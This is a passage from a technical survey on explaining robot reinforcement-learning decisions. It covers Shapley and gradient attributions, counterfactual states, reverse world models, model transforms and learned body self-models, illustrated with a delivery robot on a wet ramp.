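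*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) replies that one can keep Shapley values and use only combinations that occur in the data, as conditional removal does. But *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that two closely correlated inputs may then receive similar scores even if the model uses only one of them. If the policy on the ramp read only the load sensor, this method would still assign half the blame to the water. In practice, realistic combinations also have to come from another learned model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this raises the question of whether that model is faithful.

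*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats the choice between marginal and conditional removal as a trade-off, which seems right. Marginal removal suits an engineer who wants to know which sensors the network uses, while conditional removal suits someone who wants to know what information the decision reflects, whichever sensor supplied it. Ease of understanding is a poor guide to this choice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing input separately, which makes unrealistic combinations even more common.

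No method of removing inputs entirely solves the problem of correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof extends to conditional Shapley values. A robot has many such inputs, since a joint's position, its speed and the position of the foot below it all describe the same movement.

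The choice of scoring method can affect how much credit goes to a robot's body and how much to its surroundings. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle, then analysed its decisions on the real machine. The policy had eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. KernelSHAP, which uses marginal removal, generally gave more credit to the distances. While the arm was pulling the lever, the distances received over half of the total credit for three of the arm's four commands. *Causal SHAP*, which includes an input's indirect effects on other inputs, generally gave more credit to the joint angles. It relies on engineers to specify the order of these effects,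 and the researchers had specified that the joint angles affect the distances.

So the same pull on the lever looks like a response to the lever's position under one method and to the arm's posture under the other. Remman and colleagues favour the causal version partly because it agrees better with human intuition, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful. Their order of causes is physically reasonable, since moving a joint changes the distance to the lever. But that order describes the arm, and the network's output may still depend more on the distances than on the joint angles.

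### Actions, returns and predictions

All the scores so far concern the robot's command. Beechey and colleagues argue that an input can also affect the return, meaning the total reward the robot goes on to collect, or an estimate of that return, and that earlier work often confused these. Their framework, called SVERL, keeps the Shapley formula and changes the meaning of v(C):

- For *behaviour*, v(C) is the average action, or the average probability of an action, over the states the policy visits that match the known inputs.
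- For an *outcome*, v(C) is the return the agent would actually obtain if it knew only the inputs in C whenever it was in this state, and knew everything in all other states.
- For a *prediction*, v(C) is the average estimate of the return over matching states. It doesn't matter whether the inputs affect what the agent does.

Their main example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second it points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance always receive equal scores here, because either one is enough to identify the junction. Each of them scores:

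| | Turn taken | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The sign at the first junction makes the car turn right, but it has no effect on the return because a left turn leads to a route of the same length. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. A car that guessed there would average 4 points instead of 9, and the two inputs share the 5 points gained. The predictions start from 8.5, the average value of the two junctions. Recognising the first junction lowers the estimate by half a point, and recognising the second raises it by half a point.

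On the ramp, the load might lower the robot's speed without making a fall less likely. An explanation of the action would then give the load some credit, while an explanation of the outcome might give it none. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies computed Shapley values for an agent's value estimates. These scores show which readings made the agent expect more or less reward, and treating them as reasons for its actions would be a mistake.

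SVERL mostly uses conditional removal. Beechey and colleagues reason that a neural network tends to use all its inputs to some degree, so guaranteeing a zero score for unused inputs has little practical value, whereas the network's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. They leave the final choice of method to the user. In their framework, averaging an input's behaviour scores over everything the robot experiences always gives exactly zero. The water in the log above, for example, scores −0.175 on wet days and +0.175 on dry ones. Ranking sensors for a whole policy therefore requires using the scores' absolute values or concentrating on certain situations.

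### Learning to estimate the scores

The Shapley formula requires v(C) for every group of inputs, and n inputs form 2ⁿ groups. The two inputs on the ramp form four groups, but a walking robot's 64 readings form about 18 billion billion. Computing v(C) for each group also requires averaging over the states the robot visits.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the scores instead. The method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain an action. One receives the state with a random group of inputs hidden and is trained to predict what the policy would do with the full state. States that look alike with those inputs hidden may lead to different actions, so the best prediction is their average, which is exactly v(C). The other network outputs a score for every input at once, and is trained to make the scores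 in any group add up to the change that revealing the group would cause. After training, a single pass through this network explains a new state. Explaining outcomes also requires a network that estimates returns when the agent's information is incomplete.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would matter for a score of 0.25.

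In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states in the largest, the network that estimates v(C) needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the network that outputs the scores needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. Neither number grew noticeably with the size of the game. Training settled down in these runs, but the scores could not be checked because nobody can compute the exact values for games that large. Beechey and Şimşek also found that replacing the network for v(C) with single random samples halved the training time in the small game and gave more accurate scores.

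FastSVERL has so far explained agents with discrete actions in games and grid worlds. Robots are harder to explain because their readings are continuous, so a robot almost never meets exactly the same state twice, and its log contains few close matches for most groups of readings. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the states that the policy visits, which again raises the question of whether the model is faithful.

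### What a trotting robot relies on

Integrated gradients take much less computation, and in 2023 a group of roboticists used them to find out which readings a four-legged robot needs. They trained policies in simulation for the A1 robot to get up after a fall, trot and bound. The policies received nine kinds of reading, 64 numbers in all. At every moment the researchers scored each number against an all-zero baseline, approximating the integral with 25 steps. They then added up the scores over the whole movement and calculated each kind of reading's share of the total.

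Four kinds of reading made up about 80% of the total: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's linear velocity, and its angular velocity. The other five were joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions, foot contact, and the body's position in the world. The shares changed during a movement. As the robot got up, the direction of gravity mattered most while it rolled over, and joint positions mattered most while it rose to its feet. In bounding, the front knees mattered more than the rear knees because they cushion the landing.

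The researchers then trained new policies on the important readings alone. The policy for getting up received only joint positions and gravity. The trotting policy also received linear velocity, and the bounding policy received all four important readings. These policies achieved 94.7%, 99.1% and 93.7%, respectively, of the performance of policies with all nine readings. Policies that received only the five less important readings reached 11.7% of the full forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. The important readings were also enough for the robot to learn two new gaits, pacing and galloping.

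The retraining is much better evidence than a heat map, because it tests a prediction made from the scores. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the policies with fewer readings started practice from carefully chosen poses and those with all nine started from random ones, which may have made the smaller set look better. The retraining also shows that four readings are enough for a new policy, while the scores are about which readings the old policy used. And the all-zero baseline is an impossible input, because the gravity reading is an arrow that always has length one.

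The ranking left out one input, a clock signal that gave the trotting and bounding policies their position in each stride. Its share was 28% for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than that of any sensor reading. A full explanation of why the robot lifted a leg would often be that it had reached that point in its stride.

### The ground in the body's readings

All four important readings describe the robot's body, but none of the nine kinds of reading came from a camera or a terrain scan, so this result doesn't show that terrain matters little to a walking robot. The scores divided 100% among those nine kinds, leaving no share for direct measurements of the surroundings. The researchers repeated the analysis for trotting and bounding on rough ground and found the same important readings, but the bumps were at most 3 cm high, about an eighth of the robot's standing height. A robot can recover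 after stepping on a bump that small, which would be harder after stepping off a ledge.

Terrain can also affect the decision through the body's readings. A slope tilts the body, which changes the direction of gravity relative to it. A slip changes the body's velocity, and a foot that lands early on a bump leaves the knee at an unexpected angle. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes a line of research on "blind" walking robots, which have no sensors for their surroundings and infer what they need to know about the terrain from a history of body readings. Probes of the networks inside walking robots have also found information about the terrain. If a blind robot walks on an oily floor, every attribution method will attribute its decision to body readings, even though the oil changed the decision.

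Conversely, a depth camera pointed at the ground in front of a walking robot also sees the robot's legs. In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control*, Kim, Acosta and colleagues (2025) had to mask the legs out of the camera data before building a terrain map for Cassie, a two-legged robot.

Their policy received a terrain map, joint positions and a four-number summary of the body's balance, so the scores could have favored readings of either the surroundings or the body. Kim and colleagues computed saliency and integrated gradients on flat ground, slopes and stairs. As the terrain became harder, the joint positions influenced the policy more and the balance summary influenced it less, so a change in the surroundings made one of the body readings more important. In simulation, a policy trained without joint positions averaged 6.5 steps on the stairs before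 failing, compared with 10.0 for the policy that had them, which supports this result.

Attribution sorts reasons by the sensor that carried the information to the policy, so it can miss an explanation based on the environment. On stairs, for example, the joint positions may score highest even though the robot would have stepped differently on flat ground. A fair explanation would include both the stairs, which changed the step, and the joint readings, which the policy relied on heavily to respond to them.

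Low scores need just as much care to interpret. In the A1 study, foot contact scored low, but the important readings were correlated with all the others, so the policy may have used joint and velocity readings to detect contact. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) describes a soft-bodied four-legged robot with suction cups that walked much worse when random noise replaced its motion-sensor and ground-force readings. The noise replaced both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ground-force readings mattered alone, but it suggests that a ranking from one robot may not hold for a robot with a different body.

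*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) gives a cleaner example, using legged robots that copy a reference movement. The movement reaches the policy through two separate encoders. One uses wavelets, which split a signal into fast and slow parts, and the other has no imposed structure. To score the encoders, the researchers shuffled each one's output in turn among 1,000 simulated robots. In a humanoid, shuffling the wavelet encoder's output left the average joint error almost unchanged, at 0.2036 radians instead of 0.2035. Shuffling the other encoder's output raised the error to 0.2225, as bad as shuffling both. A policy trained with the wavelet encoder alone worked, so the encoder carried useful information even though its near-zero score meant that the policy with both encoders didn't use it. The scores were still informative, because improving the wavelet encoder helped a four-legged robot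 that relied on it but made little difference to the humanoid.

### From a bright patch to a reason

The oldest objection to attribution in reinforcement learning is that people draw conclusions from the scores without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims also proposed what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experiments.

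Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and trained agents are widely said to learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. One agent's saliency map did highlight the area around the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways or reflected the scene, the highlight didn't follow as it should have if the agent had been aiming at tunnels in general. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the display's saliency stayed almost the same. The map therefore gave no useful indication of how the display affected the agent. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring and suggesting hypotheses, but that testing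 a hypothesis requires changing the game itself.

Robots often have less ambiguous inputs than pixels. A bright patch in an image could stand for an object, its position or its colour, whereas the reading from the left front knee always means the angle of that knee. That removes one source of error, but people can still invent a reason why the angle mattered. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms either. As a caution, they cite their own 2023 paper, in which they accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's x and y coordinates and still gave an interpretation of them.

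Attribution scores can help explain why the delivery robot takes a detour whenever the yard lamps are on, but they may not be enough. If the highest scores fall on the lamps, the map reveals a bad habit that the robot's text module would have hidden. If they fall on a bright patch on the ramp, the patch could be water or a lamp's reflection, and a better scoring formula won't settle which. To find out, someone has to switch off the lamps and see which way the robot goes.

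## Showing what the environment would have had to be

Switching off the yard lamps tests one suspicion about the delivery robot. Without a suspicion to test, a computer can search for a change that would have sent the robot up the ramp. The result is a *counterfactual state*. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a state s′ that differs as little as possible from the actual state s but makes the policy choose another action, a′. Someone who asks "Why not the ramp?" then sees a yard in which the robot would have taken it.

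On the rainy day described earlier, the robot would have used the ramp if the risk of a fall had been just under 20 in 100 instead of 30, so the ramp didn't have to be dry. It would also have used the soaked ramp if the detour had taken more than 80 seconds instead of 60. These are two counterfactual states for the same decision, and only the first gives people a reason to mop the ramp. Which one is nearer to the actual state depends on how one weighs a change in the ramp's wetness against a change in the detour's length.

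### Searching for the nearest other world

One can write the search as an optimisation:

s* = argmin_s′ [ d(s, s′) + λ · miss(s′, a′) + μ · odd(s′) ]

The distance d keeps s′ close to the actual state. The second term is zero when the policy chooses a′ and grows as the policy gets further from choosing it. The third term grows as s′ becomes less like the situations the robot meets, and λ and μ set the weights. The 2022 survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* traces the first two terms to a method for classifiers by Wachter and colleagues. That method could return unrealistic inputs, so later methods added a plausibility term. An environment-based explanation must also hold the body's readings fixed, because otherwise the search may return a lighter parcel.

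In a world with few variables, a computer can find the nearest counterfactual exactly. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, measure distance by adding up the changes in numerical variables and counting one for each changed category. Their program queries the policy in neighbouring states and works outwards until the action changes. They tested it on a taxi game in which a trained agent, standing on the passenger's square, chose to pick the passenger up. Only changes of destination left this choice intact. Moving the taxi by one square altered it, as did moving the passenger. Someone interested only in the surroundings would have to exclude the taxi's move, because it changes the agent's own position.

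Camera images have too many pixels for such a search, and most changes to them produce noise. Olson and colleagues instead search among latent representations, the numbers inside the network that encode what it has inferred from the image:

z* = argmin_z [ ‖z − z_s‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)) ]

Here z_s encodes the actual state, and π(z, a′) is the probability that the policy chooses a′. The first term keeps z close to z_s, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. A generator network then turns the result into a picture. Olson and colleagues get plausible pictures without a plausibility term in the formula. They compress the representations into a space where most points correspond to realistic states, and they train the generator on frames from the game.

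This works fairly well. On a six-point scale of realism, people rated the generated Space Invaders pictures 4.0 on average and real frames 5.0. In another game, though, the generator once drew two of the player's submarines, although no training frame had contained more than one. The most informative pictures came from an agent that the researchers had made blind to its own ship. None of its counterfactual states moved the ship, as one would expect if the ship's position had no influence on the policy. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) treats the problem as translation between groups of images. It sorts states by the action the agent takes in them, then trains a network to turn a state from one group into a realistic member of another.

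A realistic state can still be unreachable from the current one. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a chess position that closely resembles the one on the board but can't be reached from it by legal moves. Similarly, a dry ramp may differ from a wet one by only a few sensor readings but take three hours of sunshine to produce. The survey argues that closeness should include the time or number of steps between two states. That seems right for advice, since a user can't act on a state that nobody can bring about. Reachability matters less for understanding the policy. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include unreachable states because the policy's response to them still shows what it depends on.

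### A world model run backwards

Singh and colleagues let the user name the action they had expected, then generate a picture of what the environment would have had to be for the agent to take it. Their agent uses DreamerV3, which learns a forward world model, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and trains the policy with it. Given the expected action, the forward model predicts the state that would have followed. From that predicted state, a second network, the *reverse world model*, estimates p(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t) to generate the state that probably came before.

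Training the reverse model requires few additions to DreamerV3, which already stores the agent's experience as sequences of images and actions. Singh and colleagues reverse these sequences, pair each image with the action that led to it, and drop the data about rewards and the ends of episodes. The reverse model learns to reconstruct the image that came before.

The generated picture can differ from the actual state because the reverse model learned from what the agent usually saw before taking the expected action, so it tends to restore the scene to the way it looked in training. If both models were perfect and every action had a single, reversible result, a step forward followed by a step back would return to the actual state, in which the agent didn't choose the expected action. The method doesn't feed the picture back to the policy to check that the policy would choose the expected action.

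Such a picture could be very useful for explaining the robot that treats lamplight as water. On a dry evening with the lamps on, the reverse model would probably draw a dry ramp with the lamps off, since that is what the robot usually saw before driving up. The only visible difference would be the lamps. On a wet, dark afternoon, the picture would differ from the yard in both water and lamps, and most people would attribute the decision to the water.

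Singh and colleagues tested their pictures on 70 people, randomly assigned to a control group of 33 and a treatment group of 37. Both groups watched videos of a simulated robot trying to make coffee by a fictional recipe, with ingredients such as lava, so that common sense about kitchens wouldn't help. In each of four scenes, the researchers had tampered with something, and the robot failed. Both groups also saw four snapshots from each video. Next to each snapshot, the treatment group saw the reverse model's picture of what the robot "expected". Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so they had a 1-in-16 chance (about 6%) of guessing right.

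| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenes | 65% | 27% |

The pictures helped by a statistically significant amount in every scene. The treatment group also reported greater satisfaction with the explanations (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). They took about as long per scene as the control group (3.55 minutes against 3.68). It is less clear whether the extra trust is welcome, because the robot had just failed four times.

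The setting favoured the method. The world was a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and the researchers overfitted each agent by training it in a single layout where nothing ever moved, so that small changes would make it fail. As a result, the reverse model had only one familiar layout to restore, and participants could find the tampering by comparing two pictures. The control group had no picture of the original layout, so the study can't rule out that an ordinary snapshot of the kitchen before the tampering would have helped just as much. Singh and colleagues hope that users will learn to steer a robot by rearranging its surroundings, but they asked participants only to identify the cause of a failure.

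### Retraining the agent in an easier world

A person may be wrong about a rule of the environment rather than about a single scene. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) look for that rule by changing a model of the environment. In their setup, the *actor* is the trained agent, and the *observer* expects it to behave in a certain way, at least in some states. The *explainer* has the model, which may be incomplete, and a list of changes to try on it.

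In their example, a taxi drives away from its passenger and towards a fuel station. The observer doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel. The explainer first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still heads for the fuel station, so ignorance of the walls can't be what misled the observer. The explainer then lets the taxi drive without fuel. After retraining, the taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the explanation is that taxis need fuel.

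Let M be the environment and M′ a changed version of it. The explainer searches for the M′ with the smallest distance d(M, M′) in which the retrained actor does what the observer expected in every state where the observer had an expectation. Most of the changes are simplifications that planning researchers invented to make problems easier to solve. Some drop a variable or a precondition, and others make an action always have its most likely outcome. The explainer tries single changes first, then combinations, in order of distance from the original.

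Each attempt requires more training, which makes the plain search slow. Finkelstein and colleagues speed it up by starting from the existing policy, first updating the states that a change directly affects, and testing changes in groups. For example, if removing every wall at once makes no difference, they don't need to test removing each wall separately.

They tried the method in 12 simulated environments, mainly puzzles and grid games, with combinations of up to three changes. The plain search came closest to the expected behaviour. The fastest version took less than a seventh of the time in one puzzle. In that version's worst single-agent environment, the retrained actor still matched 84% of the observer's expectations. The experiments show that the search can find a suitable change, but they don't show whether people find the answer helpful, because the observers were planning programs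 with some information missing.

Finkelstein and colleagues change the robot's task until the robot does what the user had in mind, whereas model reconciliation changes the user's picture of the task until the robot's plan makes sense in it. In both cases, the explanation is the difference between the original and the changed version.

Retraining makes a model transform less faithful than a counterfactual state, however, because it shows what a newly trained policy would do instead of the existing one. Suppose the lamp-fearing robot takes the detour on a dry evening, and the explainer retrains it in a yard where water isn't slippery. The new robot always takes the ramp, so the explanation is that wet ramps are slippery. That is a fair account of how the original robot acquired its habit, but it omits that the robot now responds to lamps.

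The taxi example also crosses the line between environment and self, because an empty tank is a fact about the taxi's body.

### The world as friend or enemy

People also want to know what could happen next. "What if it goes wrong?" was among the questions that mattered most to Wachowiak and colleagues' participants. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, answer it with three scenarios, each of which starts from the present state and follows the agent's actual policy for a fixed number of steps. In the best case, chance events turn out as well as possible for the agent, and in the worst case, as badly as possible. The third scenario is the most probable one.

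Saulières and colleagues prove that finding the exact best and worst cases is W[1]-hard, which means that the computing time probably has to grow steeply as the stories get longer. They therefore approximate these cases by treating the environment as a second player. This player sees the agent's state and action, chooses among the possible outcomes, and learns by reinforcement learning, as the agent did. A friendly environment receives the agent's reward, and a hostile one receives roughly the opposite. For the most probable story, the program picks the most likely outcome at every step.

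One test used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice between holes. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. To score a worst-case story, the researchers generated 10,000 random ones and counted the share that turned out no worse for the agent. On a 4-by-4 map, the best and worst cases both scored a perfect 1. On an 8-by-8 map, the best cases averaged 0.82 and the worst 0.83, partly because the players had learned little about corners that the agent seldom visited. In a second test, with four drones in a windy grid full of trees, the best cases averaged 0.92 and the worst 0.94.

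A hostile environment that fails can also be informative. On a map where a careful agent could always avoid the holes, the hostile environment learned nothing because it never pushed the agent into one. Saulières and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the agent's policy was good.

The three stories leave out the total risk of a fall, which the delivery robot's decision depended on. Suppose a robot drives up the wet ramp for 20 seconds with a total fall risk of 30 in 100, spread evenly over the climb. The risk in any one second is under 2 in 100, so the most likely outcome at every step is that the robot stays upright, and the most probable story contains no fall. The worst-case story includes a fall but doesn't show how likely it is, so a user would also need the figure of 30 in 100.

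### Places the robot has not seen

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to choose a route before it knows where the routes lead. In *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, Stein (2021) explains such choices by the robot's estimates of the space it can't see. In an example from Stein's summary of the work, a robot enters a classroom to reach a goal 100 metres away, and someone asks why it didn't follow the hallway. The robot answers that it would have done so if it had thought the classroom much less likely to lead to the goal (10% instead of 90%) and the hallway slightly more likely (95% instead of 75%). The answer shows the user that the robot badly overestimates how likely classrooms are to lead to the goal.

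The robot can give this answer because it plans with a few meaningful numbers. For each unexplored opening, a neural network looks at a camera image and estimates the probability P that the opening leads to the goal, the cost R_S of getting there if it does, and the cost R_E of exploring it if it is a dead end. The expected cost of trying that opening first is:

Q = D + P · R_S + (1 − P) · (R_E + Q_next)

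D is the distance to the opening, and Q_next is the expected cost of the best remaining option after a failure. At 90%, the robot gives little weight to the classroom being a dead end, while at 10% it expects the trip to be wasted nine times out of ten.

To explain a choice, Stein takes the difference in expected cost between the action the user preferred and the one the robot chose. A program then adjusts the neural network's weights in small steps until the preferred action has the lower expected cost, and reports how the network's estimates have changed. To keep the explanation short, the program bases the adjustment on only the most important estimates, four in most of the experiments. The other estimates also change a little because they share the same weights. The reported changes are therefore a real part of the correction, but they might not be enough on their own to alter the choice.

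Keeping the adjusted network also corrects the robot's behavior. Stein tested this on 50 simulated trips through university buildings on which the robot had done especially badly, accepting the adjustment for one bad decision per trip. An "oracle" with the complete map, rather than a human, identified the mistakes. The average distance fell by about a quarter, from 124 to 94. On the same trips, a simple planner that learns nothing and treats all unseen space as empty averaged 85. The corrections closed most of the gap, but the robot still traveled farther than the simple planner.

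Stein also used the procedure to train the robot through a series of small explanatory corrections. Over 1,000 new trips, the resulting robot travelled 9.1% less than the simple planner in the university buildings and 23.2% less in a maze where a green path marked the way. Without the explanatory corrections, the reductions were 5.1% and 1.3%. These results are good evidence that the explanations contain information that can improve the robot. All the tests were simulations without human users, so they don't show whether people can use that information.

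### How far beyond toy worlds

Most of this research has used grid worlds and Atari games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) compared four ways of generating counterfactuals in a setting closer to practical use, a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes between five stations and observes 38 quantities, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

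One method was a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to work without images. The other three were variants of RACCER, which looks for counterfactual states that the agent could reach in a few likely actions. The original RACCER searches a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance evolves future action sequences that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind does the same with changes to the recent past.

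| | Time per explanation | Quantities changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

All four methods produced an answer for 99 of the 100 situations the researchers selected. GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training, after which it produced answers almost instantly, but nearly a fifth of them broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes in a station than it can hold. The RACCER methods' answers followed these rules because the methods search within the simulator.

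The column on changed quantities is the most discouraging. Even the best method altered about 12 of the 38 quantities on average, and the others altered more than 20. A list of 12 things that would have had to be different is hard to call a reason for a decision. Gajcin and colleagues didn't ask any users about the explanations, which they name as a limitation. The RACCER methods would also be difficult to run on a physical robot, because they need to return to the same state repeatedly to try different actions. The bike simulator needed a special function for this, and the physical world has no equivalent.

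Work on robots with cameras has produced some of the missing parts. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses a generative image model to edit what the robot's cameras see, for instance by adding an object to the scene, and predicts which changes will make the policy perform worse. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) compares a robot's actions in pairs of scenes that differ only in details irrelevant to the task. Both are meant to help engineers find and repair weaknesses, but comparing π(e, b) with π(e′, b) can also be used to check an environment-based explanation, in this case for policies that work from realistic images. The engineers choose which kinds of change to try, so these methods don't search for the nearest change that would produce a particular action.

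### Whose world the explanation describes

Because a world model is part of the agent, one can object that a picture the model generates shows what the agent believes about the world, so the explanation is really about the agent. Singh and colleagues' description of the world model as the agent's understanding of its environment supports this objection.

The objection is partly right. A model of the yard is about ramps and lamps, and storing it in the same machine as a self-model doesn't make it a self-model. But the robot's beliefs about the yard can be false. The freshly painted ramp only looked wet, so a picture of it without the "water" shows a change nobody could make by mopping the ramp.

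The remedy is to test the policy. Elashkin and Grumberg need no world model, because they give the policy the changed state and record its action. One can do the same with a picture from any source, or rebuild the scene and run the robot in it. If the robot then does what the user expected, the environment-based explanation holds, even if the model that suggested it is poor. Without such a test, even "what the agent expected" is a generous description of Singh and colleagues' pictures, because the policy never uses the reverse world model, a separate network that learned from the same experience.

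Stein's explanations can't pass this test, and aren't meant to. The robot's decision would change only if its estimate did, so opening a new route behind the classroom wall, where the robot couldn't see it, would make no difference. These explanations are about the robot's beliefs about its surroundings, so they fit neither of the two categories neatly. Stein also warns that the estimates may not be the robot's real beliefs. A robot can sometimes perform better by overestimating the chance that an opening leads to the goal, because it then misses fewer routes. A user who takes the 90% literally will then be misled.

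Even an accurate world model may not describe the particular conditions the robot faced. Suppose a robot climbs a wet ramp at 0.7 m/s and slides 20 cm, and someone asks how far it would have slid at 0.3 m/s. The model has learned that slides average 12 cm at the higher speed and 4 cm at the lower, so it predicts 4 cm. But this ramp was unusually slippery, which the prediction doesn't take into account. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a counterfactual should replay the same world with one decision changed. If friction or an object's mass changes as well, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the decision.

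More data of the usual kind won't solve this. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on observed transitions can't answer such questions by itself, and *WhatIf* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, gives a simple example of why. Let U be a hidden disturbance, equally likely to push either way. In one possible world, two actions both lead to the outcome U. In another, the first leads to U and the second to −U. Each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both worlds, and a robot only sees the result of the action it took. Its data therefore can't be used to determine which world it is in, even though the other action would have had the same outcome in the first world and the opposite outcome in the second.

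Both papers start from what actually happened and add the predicted effect of changing the action. On the ramp, the model predicts that the lower speed shortens the slide by 8 cm, so the corrected answer is 20 − 8 = 12 cm. This assumes that slowing down helps by about the same amount on every ramp, but on a very slippery one it might help much more or hardly at all.

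## How a robot learns a model of its own body

Engineers can have a robot move its arm again whenever they want more data, but they cannot recreate yesterday's rain to see how far the robot would have slid at a lower speed. For two decades, roboticists have used robots' own movements to train *body models*, self-models that predict where a robot's parts will be or how they will move.

### From joint angles to the hand

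*Forward kinematics* is the function that turns joint angles into the position of the hand. Suppose an arm moves in a flat plane and has an upper arm of length l₁ and a forearm of length l₂. With the shoulder at angle θ₁ and the elbow bent by θ₂, the hand is at

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

*Inverse kinematics* is the opposite problem of finding joint angles that put the hand on a target.

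The *Jacobian*, J, is the table of derivatives of the hand's position with respect to the joint angles. It converts a small turn of the joints, δθ, into a small movement of the hand:

δp = J δθ

If the links are 0.4 m and 0.3 m long, with the shoulder at zero and the elbow at a right angle, the hand is at (0.4, 0.3). Turning the shoulder by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, moves the hand by −3 mm in x and +4 mm in y. Turning the elbow by the same amount moves the hand by −3 mm in x and does not change y. When the arm is stretched out straight along x, both entries for x are zero, so no small turn of either joint can move the hand further out.

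Engineers usually copy the link lengths from a design drawing. To learn them instead, the robot sends random commands to its motors, a procedure known as *motor babbling*. After each command it records the joint angles θ_k and the position p_k at which a camera finds the hand. A program then looks for the lengths whose predictions f lie closest to the records:

minimise over l₁, l₂:  Σ_k ‖ p_k − f(θ_k; l₁, l₂) ‖²

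One accurate record with the elbow at a right angle determines both lengths. A record with the arm straight determines only their sum, because links of 0.5 m and 0.2 m would also put the hand at 0.7 m. Random movements provide the varied arm positions needed for the fit. If nobody knows how many links the robot has or what shape they are, a neural network can replace f, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

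### One arm, two cups

Suppose the arm tries to pick up a cup only if inverse kinematics finds a solution. Someone puts a cup 0.75 m from the shoulder. The arm reaches at most 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 m, so it refuses. "The cup is too far" and "I reach 0.7 m" describe the same 5 cm gap, the first by the cup's position and the second by the arm's reach. Moving the cup 5 cm closer or making the arm 5 cm longer would reverse the refusal.

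Now someone replaces the forearm with one 0.2 m long, and the robot relearns its body. Its reach is now 0.6 m, so it again does not reach for the cup, which stands at 0.65 m. "The cup is too far" is still true, since the robot would take a cup at 0.6 m. But that doesn't explain why the robot took the cup from the same spot yesterday and won't today. Nothing outside the robot has changed, so only its self-model explains the difference.

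Like the robot that stayed slow after someone had removed its load, the arm acts on its model even when the model is wrong:

| Actual reach | Reach in the model | What happens with a cup at 0.65 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.7 m | The arm takes the cup |
| 0.6 m | 0.7 m | The arm tries, and the hand stops 10 cm from the cup |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | The arm refuses |
| 0.7 m | 0.6 m | The arm refuses a cup it could have taken |

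In the last row, "I reach 0.6 m" is wrong about the arm, but it correctly explains why the robot refused. An engineer who hears it can measure the arm and find the mistake.

### From stick figures to whole bodies

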